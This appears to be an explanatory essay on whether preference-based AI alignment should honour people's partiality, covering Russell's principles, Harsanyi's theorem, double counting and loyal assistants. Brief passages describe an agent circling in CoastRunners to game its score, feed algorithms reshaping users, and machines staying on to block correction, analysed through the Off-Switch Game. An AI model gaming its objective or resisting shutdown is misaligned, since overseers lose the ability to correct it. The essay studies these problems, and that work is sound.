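# Should AI Satisfy Human Preferences That Favour Particular People?

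## Human preferences as a machine's goal, and what makes a preference partial

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. Because "values" is vague and a machine needs something it can calculate with, researchers have mostly used preferences instead, meaning which options a person would choose over others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the preferentist approach and describes it as the dominant practice in the field, one that many researchers follow without arguing for it. On this approach, a machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can, and a machine that serves many people should satisfy their preferences taken together.

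People's preferences are partial. A father cares more about his daughter's fever than about a stranger's, and a novelist cares more about finishing her own book than about whether somebody else finishes one. A machine that learns what these people want also learns their partiality. Alignment researchers and moral philosophers disagree about whether the machine should act on that partiality, and about what would then happen to people whom nobody favours.

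### Preference, utility and well-being

A preference is a comparison. Someone who would take tea over coffee prefers tea, which leaves open by how much.

A person's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how strongly she prefers it, all her concerns included. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to get such numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and we set her utility for tea at 1 and for water at 0. If she finds getting coffee for certain exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of tea and a 20 per cent chance of water, her utility for coffee is 0.8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules chooses as if she were maximising the expected value (the probability-weighted average) of such a number. One rule,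 transitivity, requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another, completeness, requires that given any two options, she prefers one of them or finds them equally good.

The 1 and the 0 in that procedure were arbitrary, and 100 and 50 would have worked as well. So we cannot tell from two people's choices whether a point of utility for one is worth a point for the other, which is a problem when a machine has to serve both. Combining several people's preferences into one ranking or objective is called aggregation. The simplest way to do it is to add up their utilities, but somebody first has to put those utilities on a common scale.

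Utility also differs from how well a person's life goes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, lists six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests or well-being, and moral values. He points out that preferences and well-being can differ in several ways. Addicts prefer things that harm them. People who have had few opportunities may come to want less, so a machine that satisfied their wants would leave them badly off. People also have preferences about the conduct and lives of others, and some of these are malicious.

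That last gap matters most here, and it calls for a narrower term. Intrinsic well-being is how well a person's own life goes, leaving out her concern for others. When a mother's son recovers from an illness in another city, her utility rises because she wanted him to recover, but her intrinsic well-being may not change. The two are harder to separate in practice, since she will probably sleep better once he is well, which improves her own life. But the distinction still holds, because she would want him to recover even if she never heard the news.

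### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the best-known proposal for building machines around human preferences in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He offered it as a replacement for what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it.

Russell objects to the standard model because people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly. He gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and found that his food did too. Gabriel describes an AI agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. It drove in circles, scoring heavily and never finishing the race. The clearest example in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is social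 media. Programs that choose what to show people in order to maximise clicks can get more clicks by changing the users, since more predictable users are easier to get clicks from.

These errors do more harm as machines become more capable. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually do better at it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and blocking interference, so people who gave a powerful machine a slightly wrong goal might not get the chance to correct it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the standard model "a mistake" and traces it to the definition of human intelligence. It is reasonable to call a person intelligent for achieving her own objectives, because she is entitled to pursue them, but researchers applied the same definition to machines, which have no such entitlement.

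His replacement has three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Under the first principle, the machine has no interests of its own. Russell uses "preferences" to mean preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones, so they cover everything a person might care about in how the world goes, even outside her own life.

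The second contributes most to safety, as a small calculation shows. Rohin Shah's *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible* goes through the Off-Switch Game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot can act, shut itself down, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot gives a 60 per cent chance to its plan being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she allows the plan when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so waiting is the best option. A robot that was certain of the +10 would gain nothing by waiting, and every machine with a fixed objective is in that position. Shah also reports that waiting loses some of its value if the person makes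 mistakes, and that a machine that is confidently wrong about her preferences may ignore the switch.

"Behaviour" in the third principle includes choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions, and even the objects and institutions people have made. It is unreliable evidence of what people prefer. If someone makes a move that loses her a chess game, a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. The machine therefore needs some account of how people fall short of their own aims.

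None of this specifies which preferences people ought to have. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies to a critic that nobody he knows in alignment research expects to put a single universal set of human values into a machine. His machine would learn what each person prefers, including any preference for their own family. He would exclude some preferences about other people, though. In slides for a 2019 talk, he proposes to "zero out" what he calls negative altruism, under which he lists sadism, pride and envy, but not extra care for one's own child. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

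### Assistance games and reward models

An assistance game is a formal model of the three principles. In the simplest case, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's payoff, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot begins with a set of guesses about the payoff, each with a probability, and revises them as the two interact. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a person's goals from her behaviour, but it assumes that she is acting alone. In an assistance game she knows that the robot is learning, so she can teach it, for instance by doing a task slowly or correcting its first attempt, and the robot can take into account that she is teaching. Researchers have extended the model to people who act irrationally, people who do not know their own preferences, and several people at once.

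A reward model is a cruder tool, and developers have used it widely to train chatbots. People look at two outputs from an AI system and pick the better one. After many such comparisons, a model learns to give each output a score, so that the scores predict the picks. The usual assumption, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose noisily and are likelier to pick an option the higher its utility for them. With two outputs whose scores are r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person picks the first is

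P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

where β stands for how reliably people choose in line with their preferences. At β = 0 they toss a coin. At β = 1, an output that leads by one point wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95 per cent. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. In practice the comparisons come from many people and the result is one score.

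Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human error is not random noise of this sort, because people depart from their preferences systematically. For example, the wording of a question sways them, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Another loss of information matters more for partial preferences. A score, like a utility, is a single number, so if a mother picks one answer because it would be better for her son, the score reflects how strongly she preferred it, but not why.

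### What "partial" means

The word "partial" has three meanings in this literature, and only one of them concerns favouring people.

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, defines partiality in his survey *The Ethics of Partiality* as special concern for oneself and for people to whom one has a personal tie. He says most people think they may put their friends and children ahead of strangers, even when a stranger would gain more. He gives the example of someone who provides two units of happiness to an old friend when she could have provided five to a stranger. Her choice implies that she gives the friend's happiness at least two and a half times as much weight as the stranger's. People can give their projects special weight too, as when a man practises the drums for an afternoon that he could have spent doing more good elsewhere. On the common-sense view, some partiality is also required,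 and a parent who treated her own child as just another child would be doing something wrong. Philosophers dispute what, if anything, justifies partiality. Some point to the value of a person's projects, some to the relationship and some to the friend or child herself.

A partial preference gives particular people or projects more weight than others because of their tie to the person who holds it. A nurse who wants a certain boy to go first because he is the sickest child on the ward has no partial preference, since she would want another child to go first if that child became sicker. The boy's mother wants him to go first because he is hers, so her preference is partial. A partial preference need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* counts behaviour as altruistic if its motive is to benefit someone else for that person's sake. By this definition the mother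 is altruistic towards her son, though a child further down the queue may be worse off as a result.

Stuart Armstrong, who researches value learning (building systems that infer their objective from evidence about people), uses "partial preference" to mean a small, incomplete judgement from which a fuller ranking might be built. An example would be the thought that a waiting room with chairs is better than one without, other things being equal. "Preference fragment" is a safer name for this, since it avoids confusion with preferences that favour particular people.

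Finally, mathematicians call a ranking partial if it leaves some pairs of options uncompared. Someone offered a post abroad may be unable to rank it against staying near her family. She probably doesn't find the two equally good, because then an extra hundred pounds in salary would tip her towards the post, and most people in her position would still be stuck. Her ranking has a gap, which breaks the completeness rule, so no single utility number can represent her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that human values may often be incommensurable in this way, and they suggest representing preferences by ranges, or by several numbers side by side. "Incomplete" is the better word for such a ranking, because whether a ranking has gaps doesn't depend on whether it favours particular people.

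### Ana, Ben and Cora

In a simple example of the disagreement, a clinic has one free appointment, which could go to Ben or Cora. It would raise Ben's intrinsic well-being by 10 or Cora's by 13. Ben's mother, Ana, would not benefit directly either way. No one gives Cora's well-being special weight, and she gives no special weight to anyone else's.

In *Human Compatible* Russell writes a person's utility as her own intrinsic well-being plus the intrinsic well-being of others, each multiplied by a caring factor, which is the weight she gives to that other person. Ana and Ben each have a caring factor of 0.5 for the other. With W for intrinsic well-being and U for utility,

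U(Ana) = W(Ana) + 0.5 × W(Ben)

U(Ben) = W(Ben) + 0.5 × W(Ana)

U(Cora) = W(Cora)

| Who gets the appointment | Change for Ana | Change for Ben | Change for Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: intrinsic well-being | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Ben: utility | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| Cora: intrinsic well-being | 0 | 0 | +13 |
| Cora: utility | 0 | 0 | +13 |

In Russell's version, the caring factor multiplies Ben's intrinsic well-being and leaves out his own concern for Ana. If Ana cared about Ben's utility instead, her gain would please him, his pleasure would please her, and so on in ever smaller steps. The sums would converge to larger values, about 6.7 for Ana and 13.3 for Ben.

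The figures rest on the assumptions that three people's well-being can be put on one scale, which no set of choices could establish by itself, and that Ana and Ben have no concern for Cora, though real people would usually have a little. Still, the case resembles one familiar in ethics. Lange describes a society of three people, A, B and C, in which A and B become close. A and B each gain a companion who will now put them first, while C, who had no part in it, loses out whenever A or B cannot help everyone. Philosophers call this the distributive objection to special duties.

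The machine in the case might be the clinic's scheduler, with all three people as its principals, the people it acts for. Or it might be Ana's personal assistant, which would make Ben and Cora third parties, people it affects but does not act for. Researchers and philosophers have given four main answers to what such a machine should serve, and the choice of answer can change who goes to the clinic.

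A machine could serve everyone's preferences by adding up the utilities of all the people its action affects and choosing the action with the largest total. It could be a loyal AI, whose only objective is to satisfy its owner's preferences, so that other people count exactly as much as the owner cares about them. It could add up only self-regarding preferences, which are about a person's own life. This would leave out other-regarding preferences, which are about how other people's lives go and which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called "external". Or it could follow the rules of its role, as a good scheduler or a good assistant would, under standards that the people it affects have agreed on.

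## The case for serving everyone's preferences added together

The clinic's scheduler acts for Ana, Ben and Cora, who cannot all have what they want. The idea of adding up their utilities goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the British philosophers who developed utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good in total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the most influential modern argument for it in 1955, and he relied much less on benevolence than they did. He asked how someone acting for a group must choose if their choices are to be consistent.

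### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi made three assumptions. Each person's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, so a utility number can represent them. The preferences of whoever chooses for the group (here, the machine) obey the same rules. And whenever every person is indifferent between two options, the machine is indifferent too. He proved that any such machine chooses as if it were maximising

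U(machine) = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is a fixed number, her weight. If we also assume that the machine prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

For the proof, we can write each option as a list of every person's utility for it. Everyone is indifferent between two options with the same list, so the machine must be too, and its utility for an option can depend only on the list. If a gamble gives an even chance of two options, each person's utility for it lies halfway between her utilities for the two options, so the gamble's list lies halfway between the options' lists. The machine's utility follows the same rules, so it also lies halfway between its utilities for the two options. The same reasoning works for any odds, and the only functions that behave this way are weighted sums, plus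 a constant that affects no choice.

*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to a powerful AI that acts for all of humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such an AI should do what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought better. The post replaces the indifference assumption with one that is easier to accept: if every person prefers A to B, the machine does too. A machine that isn't maximising a weighted sum will, in some possible case, choose B when everyone prefers A.

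Suppose a clinic has one dose of a drug for two patients, Ben and Cora. The whole dose is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and the clinic can also split it into two weak doses worth 4 each. A designer who values equality might have an AI judge each outcome by how the worse-off patient does. Splitting the dose scores 4, while tossing a coin for the whole dose scores 0 because one patient always ends up with nothing, so the AI splits it. But Ben and Cora would both prefer the coin toss, which has an expected value of 5 for each of them. These numbers are utilities, so they already include any dislike of risk. The AI has overruled both patients for the sake of equality between them.

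Coin tosses are also a problem for the theorem. If Ben and Cora had equal claims on the dose, most people would think a toss fairer than just handing it to Ben. A machine with equal weights rates the two options the same, because the total is 10 either way. A commenter on the forum post describes two agents, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so both would gain by agreeing to a fifty-fifty lottery. But no weighted sum ranks the lottery above both certain outcomes, and a machine that picked one would give the loser a reason to shut it down. The builders could toss the coin first and then give the machine the winner's weights. That would carry out the lottery, but the resulting machine would serve only the winner. So the theorem is more convincing for a machine that is already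 making decisions than for one that rival groups still have to agree to build.

Russell adopts Harsanyi's approach in *Human Compatible* (pages 219 to 221), mostly because it fits his own first principle. Harsanyi held that only a person's own wants and preferences can settle what is good for her, so a designer who follows this approach does not have to decide what people ought to want. Harsanyi also argued that an impersonal chooser should give everyone equal weight, but he meant this as a guide to public decisions and did not expect private individuals to be so selfless.

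Russell thinks that machines can be impartial. Unlike machines, people have rights of their own, which may conflict with any duty to act for others. We don't normally require people to die to save strangers, but we would require it of a robot. A machine also doesn't adopt the preferences it learns. Russell's example is a household robot that cooks no meat for its vegetarian owners but will grill steaks for the neighbours who borrow it. Similarly, a scheduler can learn that Ana puts Ben first without favouring him. If Ben gets the appointment, it is because both he and Ana want him to have it. Like Harsanyi, Russell would not count people's preferences for others to suffer. He also rejects machines that serve only their owners, because a machine whose owner cared about nobody else would harm people on her behalf.

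### Putting people on one scale

The theorem does not determine the weights. "Equal weights" has no meaning until people's utilities are on a common scale, because doubling all of Cora's numbers would double her influence on the total without changing her preferences.

Some economists have thought that no common scale exists for comparing different people's preferences. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that one person's feelings might be a thousand times stronger than another's without anyone ever finding out, and Kenneth Arrow held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning.

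Russell is more hopeful. He suspects that people's scales differ, but not by very large factors, and he suggests that a machine could start with broad guesses and improve them by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience. If two people's brains and faces respond to a lollipop in nearly the same way, it would be odd to insist that one enjoys it a million times more. He also suggests common units such as time, against which we might compare a lollipop or a pinprick with five extra minutes in an airport lounge. Brain evidence seems more promising than time. Five minutes in a lounge may be nothing to a man with a good book and a great deal to a mother whose child is ill at home, so using time as the unit already assumes how much the minutes matter to each of them.

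If people's scales did differ enormously, adding their preferences together would produce what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, a person who feels everything so intensely that the total is always higher when he gets everyone else's share. The forum post proposes multiplying the monster's utility by a small number. The theorem allows this, but whoever picks the number is then making the moral decision about how much his preferences count.

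Another approach is to scale everyone's utilities by a fixed procedure. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, goes through several. In range scaling, each person's worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. He points out that people can gain by exaggerating, claiming that everything they like is worth 1 and everything else 0. Range scaling can also give a weak partial preference as much weight as a strong personal need. If the clinic's two options are the only ones, Ben scores 1 for his own appointment, Ana scores 1 for Ben's appointment too, and Cora scores 1 for hers. Ben wins by 2 to 1, and he would still win if Ana's caring factor were 0.01 and Cora's illness were fatal. Adding options that Ana wants for herself would shrink her score for Ben's appointment, but then the result would depend on which options somebody put on the list.

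Demski also considers John Nash's bargaining solution, which chooses the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have if talks failed. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change which outcome is chosen, so the method needs no common scale. But it rewards threats. If two people are dividing a dollar and one can destroy 20 dollars of the other's money, the threatened person's gain from a deal includes keeping the 20 dollars, and the product is highest when the threatener gets the whole dollar.

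Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, leaves the scale question unanswered so that he can make the rest of the sum precise. He wanted a definition that does not take for granted who the people are or what they want. His model world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state step by step according to fixed rules. For any pattern of cells s that appears in it, he asks how likely it is that the pattern has a given utility function u as its goal, using Bayes' theorem:

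P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is high if s is something a rational chooser would pick to maximise u, and P(u) is higher for simpler goals. A pattern's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities, and the goal is to maximise the sum of welfare over all patterns at all times. A pattern that pursues nothing in particular should mostly get utility functions that give every outcome the same value, which don't affect any choice.

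Oesterheld's utility functions apply to the whole history of the world. So if we found a pattern that corresponds to Ana, its utility function would include what she wants for Ben, and her concern for him would be added to the total along with his own concern for himself. Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody can compute the sum, even in principle, and that some class of trivial patterns with trivial goals might dominate it. He says he will either ignore the problem of putting agents on one scale or hope that treating everyone alike when working out their utilities is fair enough.

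### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's proof also assumes that everyone gives the same probabilities to what might happen. Russell says any parent knows this is false even of siblings. In a numerical version of his example, Robbie the robot is looking after two children. Alice wants to go to the cinema and is 90 per cent sure it will rain. Bob wants to go to the beach and is 90 per cent sure it will be sunny. Each child's favourite outing is worth 1 to that child, whatever the weather, and the other is worth 0.

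If Robbie tosses a coin, each child expects 0.5. If Robbie promises the cinema if it rains and the beach if it's sunny, each child expects 0.9, because each is confident that the weather will lead to their preferred outing. But with fixed weights, Robbie never strictly prefers this plan. If Alice's weight is slightly larger, they go to the cinema even when it's sunny. So a machine that maximises a fixed weighted sum can reject a plan that everybody prefers, which the theorem was supposed to rule out.

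*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that fixed weights are not generally compatible with Pareto optimality when people's beliefs differ. (A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for someone and worse for nobody.) Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that a Pareto-optimal machine must judge how well an action would serve each person by that person's own beliefs. It must also keep multiplying each person's weight by the probability that their beliefs gave to what the machine then observes. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 1, and Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 while Bob thinks it is 0.1. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1, so they go to the cinema, as Alice prefers. If it is sunny, the weights swap. *Servant of Many Masters* likens this to settling a bet that both sides expected to win. Russell, in *Provably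 Beneficial AI*, credits a later version of the result to Andrew Critch, Nishant Desai and himself.

The rule is appealing for two children and one afternoon, but it could be harsh over a lifetime. Suppose Ana is certain that Ben's fever will get worse and Cora is fairly sure that it won't. If the fever doesn't get worse, Ana's preferences will count for less relative to Cora's in every later decision, including ones unrelated to fevers. Both women would have agreed to this in advance, since each trusted her own judgement, but anxious parents would do badly under it.

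In the comments, the forum post's author suggests a way round this. A machine that forecasts better than any of us could estimate what each person would want if she shared its forecasts. Robbie would tell the children the forecast, they would stop disagreeing about the weather, and the weights could stay fixed. This looks preferable when the machine's forecasts really are better, because it corrects Ana's mistake instead of letting her lose a bet on it. But people would no longer get the plan they would have chosen with their actual beliefs.

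### How Ben comes to count for more than one

Ana's concern for Ben enters the sum through her own utility, which in Russell's model (page 228 of *Human Compatible*) is W(Ana) + 0.5 × W(Ben), with W for intrinsic well-being as before. To find out how much one person's well-being counts in the total, we collect all the terms that contain it. Ben's well-being appears in his own utility with a multiplier of 1, in Ana's with a multiplier of 0.5 and in Cora's with a multiplier of 0, so it counts 1.5 times. In general,

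total = the sum, over every person j, of W_j × (1 + everyone else's caring factors for j)

Ana also counts 1.5, because Ben cares about her, and Cora counts 1. The 10 points that Ben would gain from the appointment become 15, which is more than Cora's 13. Cora would get the appointment only if it were worth more than 15 points to her. If Ben also had a father and a sister with caring factors of 0.5, he would count 2.5, and Cora would have to gain more than 25. This is double counting, which means giving a person's well-being extra weight in a sum because other people care about it.

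A defender of adding preferences together would reply that the sum doesn't double-count anything. Ana wants Ben to recover, so if he goes without treatment, two people are disappointed instead of one. A machine that ignored her disappointment would ignore one of her preferences, perhaps her strongest. But Cora would gain more from the appointment than Ben, and she loses it because she has no mother whose preference would count in her favour.

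How much Ben's family helps him depends on how we write the model. If Ana and Ben cared about each other's utility instead, then U = W + C × U, where U and W list a value for each person and C is a table of caring factors. Solving for U gives U = (I − C)⁻¹ × W, where I is the table with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With caring factors of 0.5 both ways, Ben's utility is 13.3 and Ana's is 6.7, as mentioned earlier. The total is 20, so Cora now needs more than 20.

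We could also scale each person's weights to add up to one. Ana would then put two-thirds of her weight on her own well-being and one-third on Ben's, and Ben would put two-thirds on his own and one-third on Ana's. Ben's well-being would have a total weight of 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and Cora would win with anything over 10.

| Model | Ana's utility | How much Ben's well-being counts | Cora needs more than |
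|---|---|---|---|
| People care about each other's well-being | W(Ana) + 0.5 × W(Ben) | 1.5 | 15 |
| People care about each other's utility | 1.33 × W(Ana) + 0.67 × W(Ben) | 2 | 20 |
| Weights scaled to sum to one | 0.67 × W(Ana) + 0.33 × W(Ben) | 1 | 10 |

In all three rows Ana puts half as much weight on Ben's well-being as on her own. The second row is the first multiplied by 4/3, and the third is the first multiplied by 2/3. The rows differ only in the scale on which we compare Ana and Ben with Cora, so Ana and Ben would each make the same choices in every possible situation whichever row is true. A machine could observe those choices for a lifetime without learning whether Cora needs to gain 10, 15 or 20.

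Some reasons for picking one row over another don't depend on behaviour. Russell's version gives a point of anyone's own well-being the same weight, so Ana's headache counts as much in her utility as Cora's does in hers, and Ana's love for Ben adds to that. This gives people who love others more influence on the total. Scaling to one gives every person the same total amount of concern to spread around, rather like one vote each. But Ana's headache then counts only two-thirds as much in her utility as Cora's does in hers, and only Ben's love for her makes up the missing third.

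Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, argue that people who care about each other should care about everything that matters to the other, not only about what concerns the other's own life. David Bell and Ralph Keeney had objected in an earlier paper that this leads to double counting, as when a couple at dinner keep adding to each other's pleasure. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the two equations together, as we did for Ana and Ben, gives one finite answer.

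Simon and colleagues make each person's weights add up to one, partly to avoid absurd results. If two people each valued the other's utility at twice their own well-being, the only solution would be U₁ = −(W₁ + 2W₂)/3, so a better dinner would leave them both worse off. Smaller weights can still produce very large totals. In the unscaled model, if two people have caring factors of 0.9 for each other, each person's well-being counts ten times in the total, and Ben's 10 points would become 100. With the scaling, and two-thirds of each person's weight on their own experience, Ana's utility is 0.75 × W(Ana) + 0.25 × W(Ben), and Cora again needs only 10 points.

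Simon and colleagues' answer to Bell and Keeney concerns the calculation within one couple. They compare people's well-being only as one person does when making her own decisions, and they say they are not trying to work out what is best for a group. But whether Cora should lose an appointment because Ana loves Ben is a question about a group.

### The person who cares more

Ana and her son Ben both gain from their love because it is mutual. If Ana's caring factor for Ben is 0.5 and his for her is 0, his gains still have a weight of 1.5, but hers have a weight of only 1. When both need the only available appointment, she gets it only if it would help her more than one and a half times as much as it would help him. Scaling each person's weights to add up to one makes things worse for Ana. Her gains then have a weight of 0.67 and Ben's 1.33, so she must gain more than twice as much as he would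 to get the appointment. An appointment worth 10 to her would count as only 6.7, so it would go to Cora if Cora gained 7.

Russell discusses a case like this with a selfish Alice and a kind Bob. He accepts that a machine maximising the sum will typically leave Bob with less well-being than Alice, merely because Bob is nicer. But he claims that Bob would not mind, and would resist any transfer of resources from Alice to himself. Bob may even have the higher utility, because he enjoys Alice's good fortune. For readers who find this unrealistic, Russell suggests imagining that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. He adds that if Bob did resent the outcome, we would need a different model with a term for resentment.

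The example of the daughter is persuasive, but the claim about Bob does not follow from Russell's model. Suppose Alice and Bob share 100 pounds, each one's well-being is the square root of what they get (so each extra pound helps a little less), and Bob's caring factor for Alice is 0.5. Their total utility is highest when Alice gets about 69 pounds and Bob about 31. Bob's utility is then 9.7 and Alice's is 8.3, so his is higher, as Russell expected. But with an equal split Bob's utility would be 10.6, and if he could divide the money himself he would keep 80 pounds.

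This result holds for other numbers too. When the total is as high as it can be, moving a pound from Alice to Bob leaves it almost unchanged. Alice is selfish and loses by the move, so Bob must gain. The same is true of a father with a newborn. If his caring factor for her is 2, he would choose to give her 80 pounds and keep 20, while the machine would give her 90 and leave him 10. Russell is right that a devoted father will accept a very unequal division, but the machine still takes more from him than he would give, because it adds his love for his daughter to her own claim.

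Demski thinks of utilitarianism as a coalition that everyone has reason to join, and he worries that its most generous members will come off worst. He gives the example of five siblings. Four of them care about each of the others at a weight of 0.1, and the fifth, Primus, cares about each of the others at 0.2. If they care about one another's full utilities, Primus's own concerns count 1.77 times in the total and each sibling's count 1.94 times. Demski suggests that caring should cover only what the other person wants for himself. In an AI that adds up utilities, this narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since Primus's concerns then count 1.4 times and each sibling's count 1.5 times.

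One reader replied that this is the correct outcome. Primus gets part of what he wants whenever a sibling does well, so a machine meant to satisfy the whole family can give him less directly. If that gives people a reason to become less generous, or to pretend they are, the reader would change how the machine makes decisions without changing the definition of its goal.

But Bob has a considerable incentive to hide his affection for Alice. If he did, the machine would split the money equally and he would be better off, even counting his love for her. Ana has an incentive to exaggerate, because every 0.1 she adds to her apparent caring factor raises the bar for Cora by a point. A machine that learns from behaviour would have to detect both deceptions, and it might also mistake a strong affection mixed with envy for a weak affection. The reply to Demski is sound as a point about what to maximise.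 But Russell's machine gets all its information from people who know that it is learning from them, so their incentives affect what it maximises.

### The Somalia problem

Unlike a clinic's scheduler, which serves the public, a household robot has a buyer. On pages 226 and 227 of *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that researchers have solved all the problems of adding up preferences and that everyone's robot now has a suitably impartial program. Harriet comes home starving, having had no time for lunch, and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that she can make her own dinner, and then leaves.

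Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Harriet may be proud of Robbie, but she will wonder why she spent so much money on it. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and humanity would not benefit.

Counting her family's preferences doesn't help Harriet much here. Suppose her dinner is worth 1 to her and a meal is worth 50 to a hungry stranger. If her husband and child each have a caring factor of 0.5 for her, her dinner counts as 2. But if the stranger also has a husband and child who care about him as much, his meal counts as 100. Partial preferences change the result of a sum only when some people are loved more, or by more people, than others, and even then they matter less than a difference in need as large as this one.

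Russell offers several remedies but works none of them out in detail. One is for robots to coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie might not need to go. This would work if robots were plentiful. With ten million robots and work for one million, Robbie would be away a tenth of the time. But the world has more than enough need to occupy the first thousand robots on the market, so their owners would never see them, and the market would fail before it grew large enough for coordination to help.

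He also suggests that society might compensate Harriet for its claim on Robbie's time. That would remove her complaint, since she could spend the money on a restaurant or a second robot. But taxpayers would have to pay, and they are partial too. Governments could already spend far more on hungry people abroad, and their voters mostly prefer them not to. A compensation scheme would send Robbie to Somalia only for as many hours as voters were willing to pay for. That might be a good arrangement, but how much the strangers count would then depend on the budget rather than on the sum of everyone's preferences.

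Russell's first remedy is to give Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Harsanyi's theorem permits such unequal weights, and only his further argument about impersonal choosers makes them equal. A utilitarian can also defend this loyalty. Russell quotes Mill's remark that sailors go to sea with their calculations already done, and he thinks a machine may likewise do more good by following rules than by working everything out afresh. If nobody would buy an impartial robot, then robots that cook their owners' dinner first and help strangers afterwards produce a better total than impartial robots that are never built.

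The difficulty is deciding how much loyalty to give the robot. If Robbie counts Harriet's preferences three times, her dinner is worth 3 against the stranger's 50, and Robbie still leaves. Harriet would need a weight above 50 to keep Robbie at home, and a robot with weights like that is close to the purely loyal machine that Russell rejects. If the weights also depended on price, rich owners could buy more expensive robots, which would give them more influence over the world than poor owners.

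An assistant that favours its owner also indirectly favours the people she loves. Suppose Ana's assistant decides who gets the appointment and gives her utility three times the usual weight. Treating Ben raises Ana's utility by 5, which counts as 15, and his own by 10, for a total of 25. Cora would now need to gain more than 25, instead of more than 15 with equal weights.

Assistants that each have their own set of weights can also jointly bring about an outcome that is worse for everyone involved. Suppose two owners each have an assistant that counts its owner three times. Each assistant has a spare hour, which it can use to do something worth 2 to its owner or something worth 5 to the other owner. It helps its owner, because 3 × 2 = 6 is more than 1 × 5 = 5. Both owners end up with 2, when both could have had 5. Assistants with equal weights would have avoided this, as would assistants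 that could make binding agreements to swap favours, which is perhaps what Russell has in mind when he speaks of new kinds of economic relationship. But such agreements would not help a stranger who has no assistant and so has no favours to swap.

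## The case for an assistant that serves its owner

A robot with some extra loyalty to its owner is a compromise, and some people would prefer a loyal AI, which serves only its owner. Suppose Ana's personal assistant is a loyal AI. Her utility rises by 5 if the clinic treats Ben and by nothing if it treats Cora, so the assistant will try to get the appointment for Ben. It would do the same if Cora stood to gain 130 points instead of 13, or if she would die without the appointment.

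Much of this harshness comes from Ana's caring factor of 0 for Cora. If the factor were 0.1, the assistant would compare 0.5 × 10 = 5 with a tenth of Cora's gain, and would leave the appointment to Cora if she gained more than 50. Because a loyal assistant is as considerate as its owner, the case for it depends on how considerate owners are, and on what else protects people like Cora when they aren't.

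### Why Ana's assistant may take her side

On the common-sense view of partiality, Ana may ring the clinic and ask for the open appointment without checking whether somebody sicker needs it. If so, she may presumably have a secretary ask for her, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't ask a machine to do the same.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, make a similar argument about websites, many of which block AI agents. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised. The agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises hers. They add that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now work mainly for the wealthy, and that AI could give ordinary people the same help. On this view, an assistant that refused to take Ana's side would leave her worse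 off than a richer mother with a human secretary.

Another reason is that people would not buy an assistant that did not put its owner first, as Russell's Somalia problem showed. People also tell more to someone who is on their side. Ana might not describe Ben's medical history to an assistant that could use it to argue that Cora should go first.

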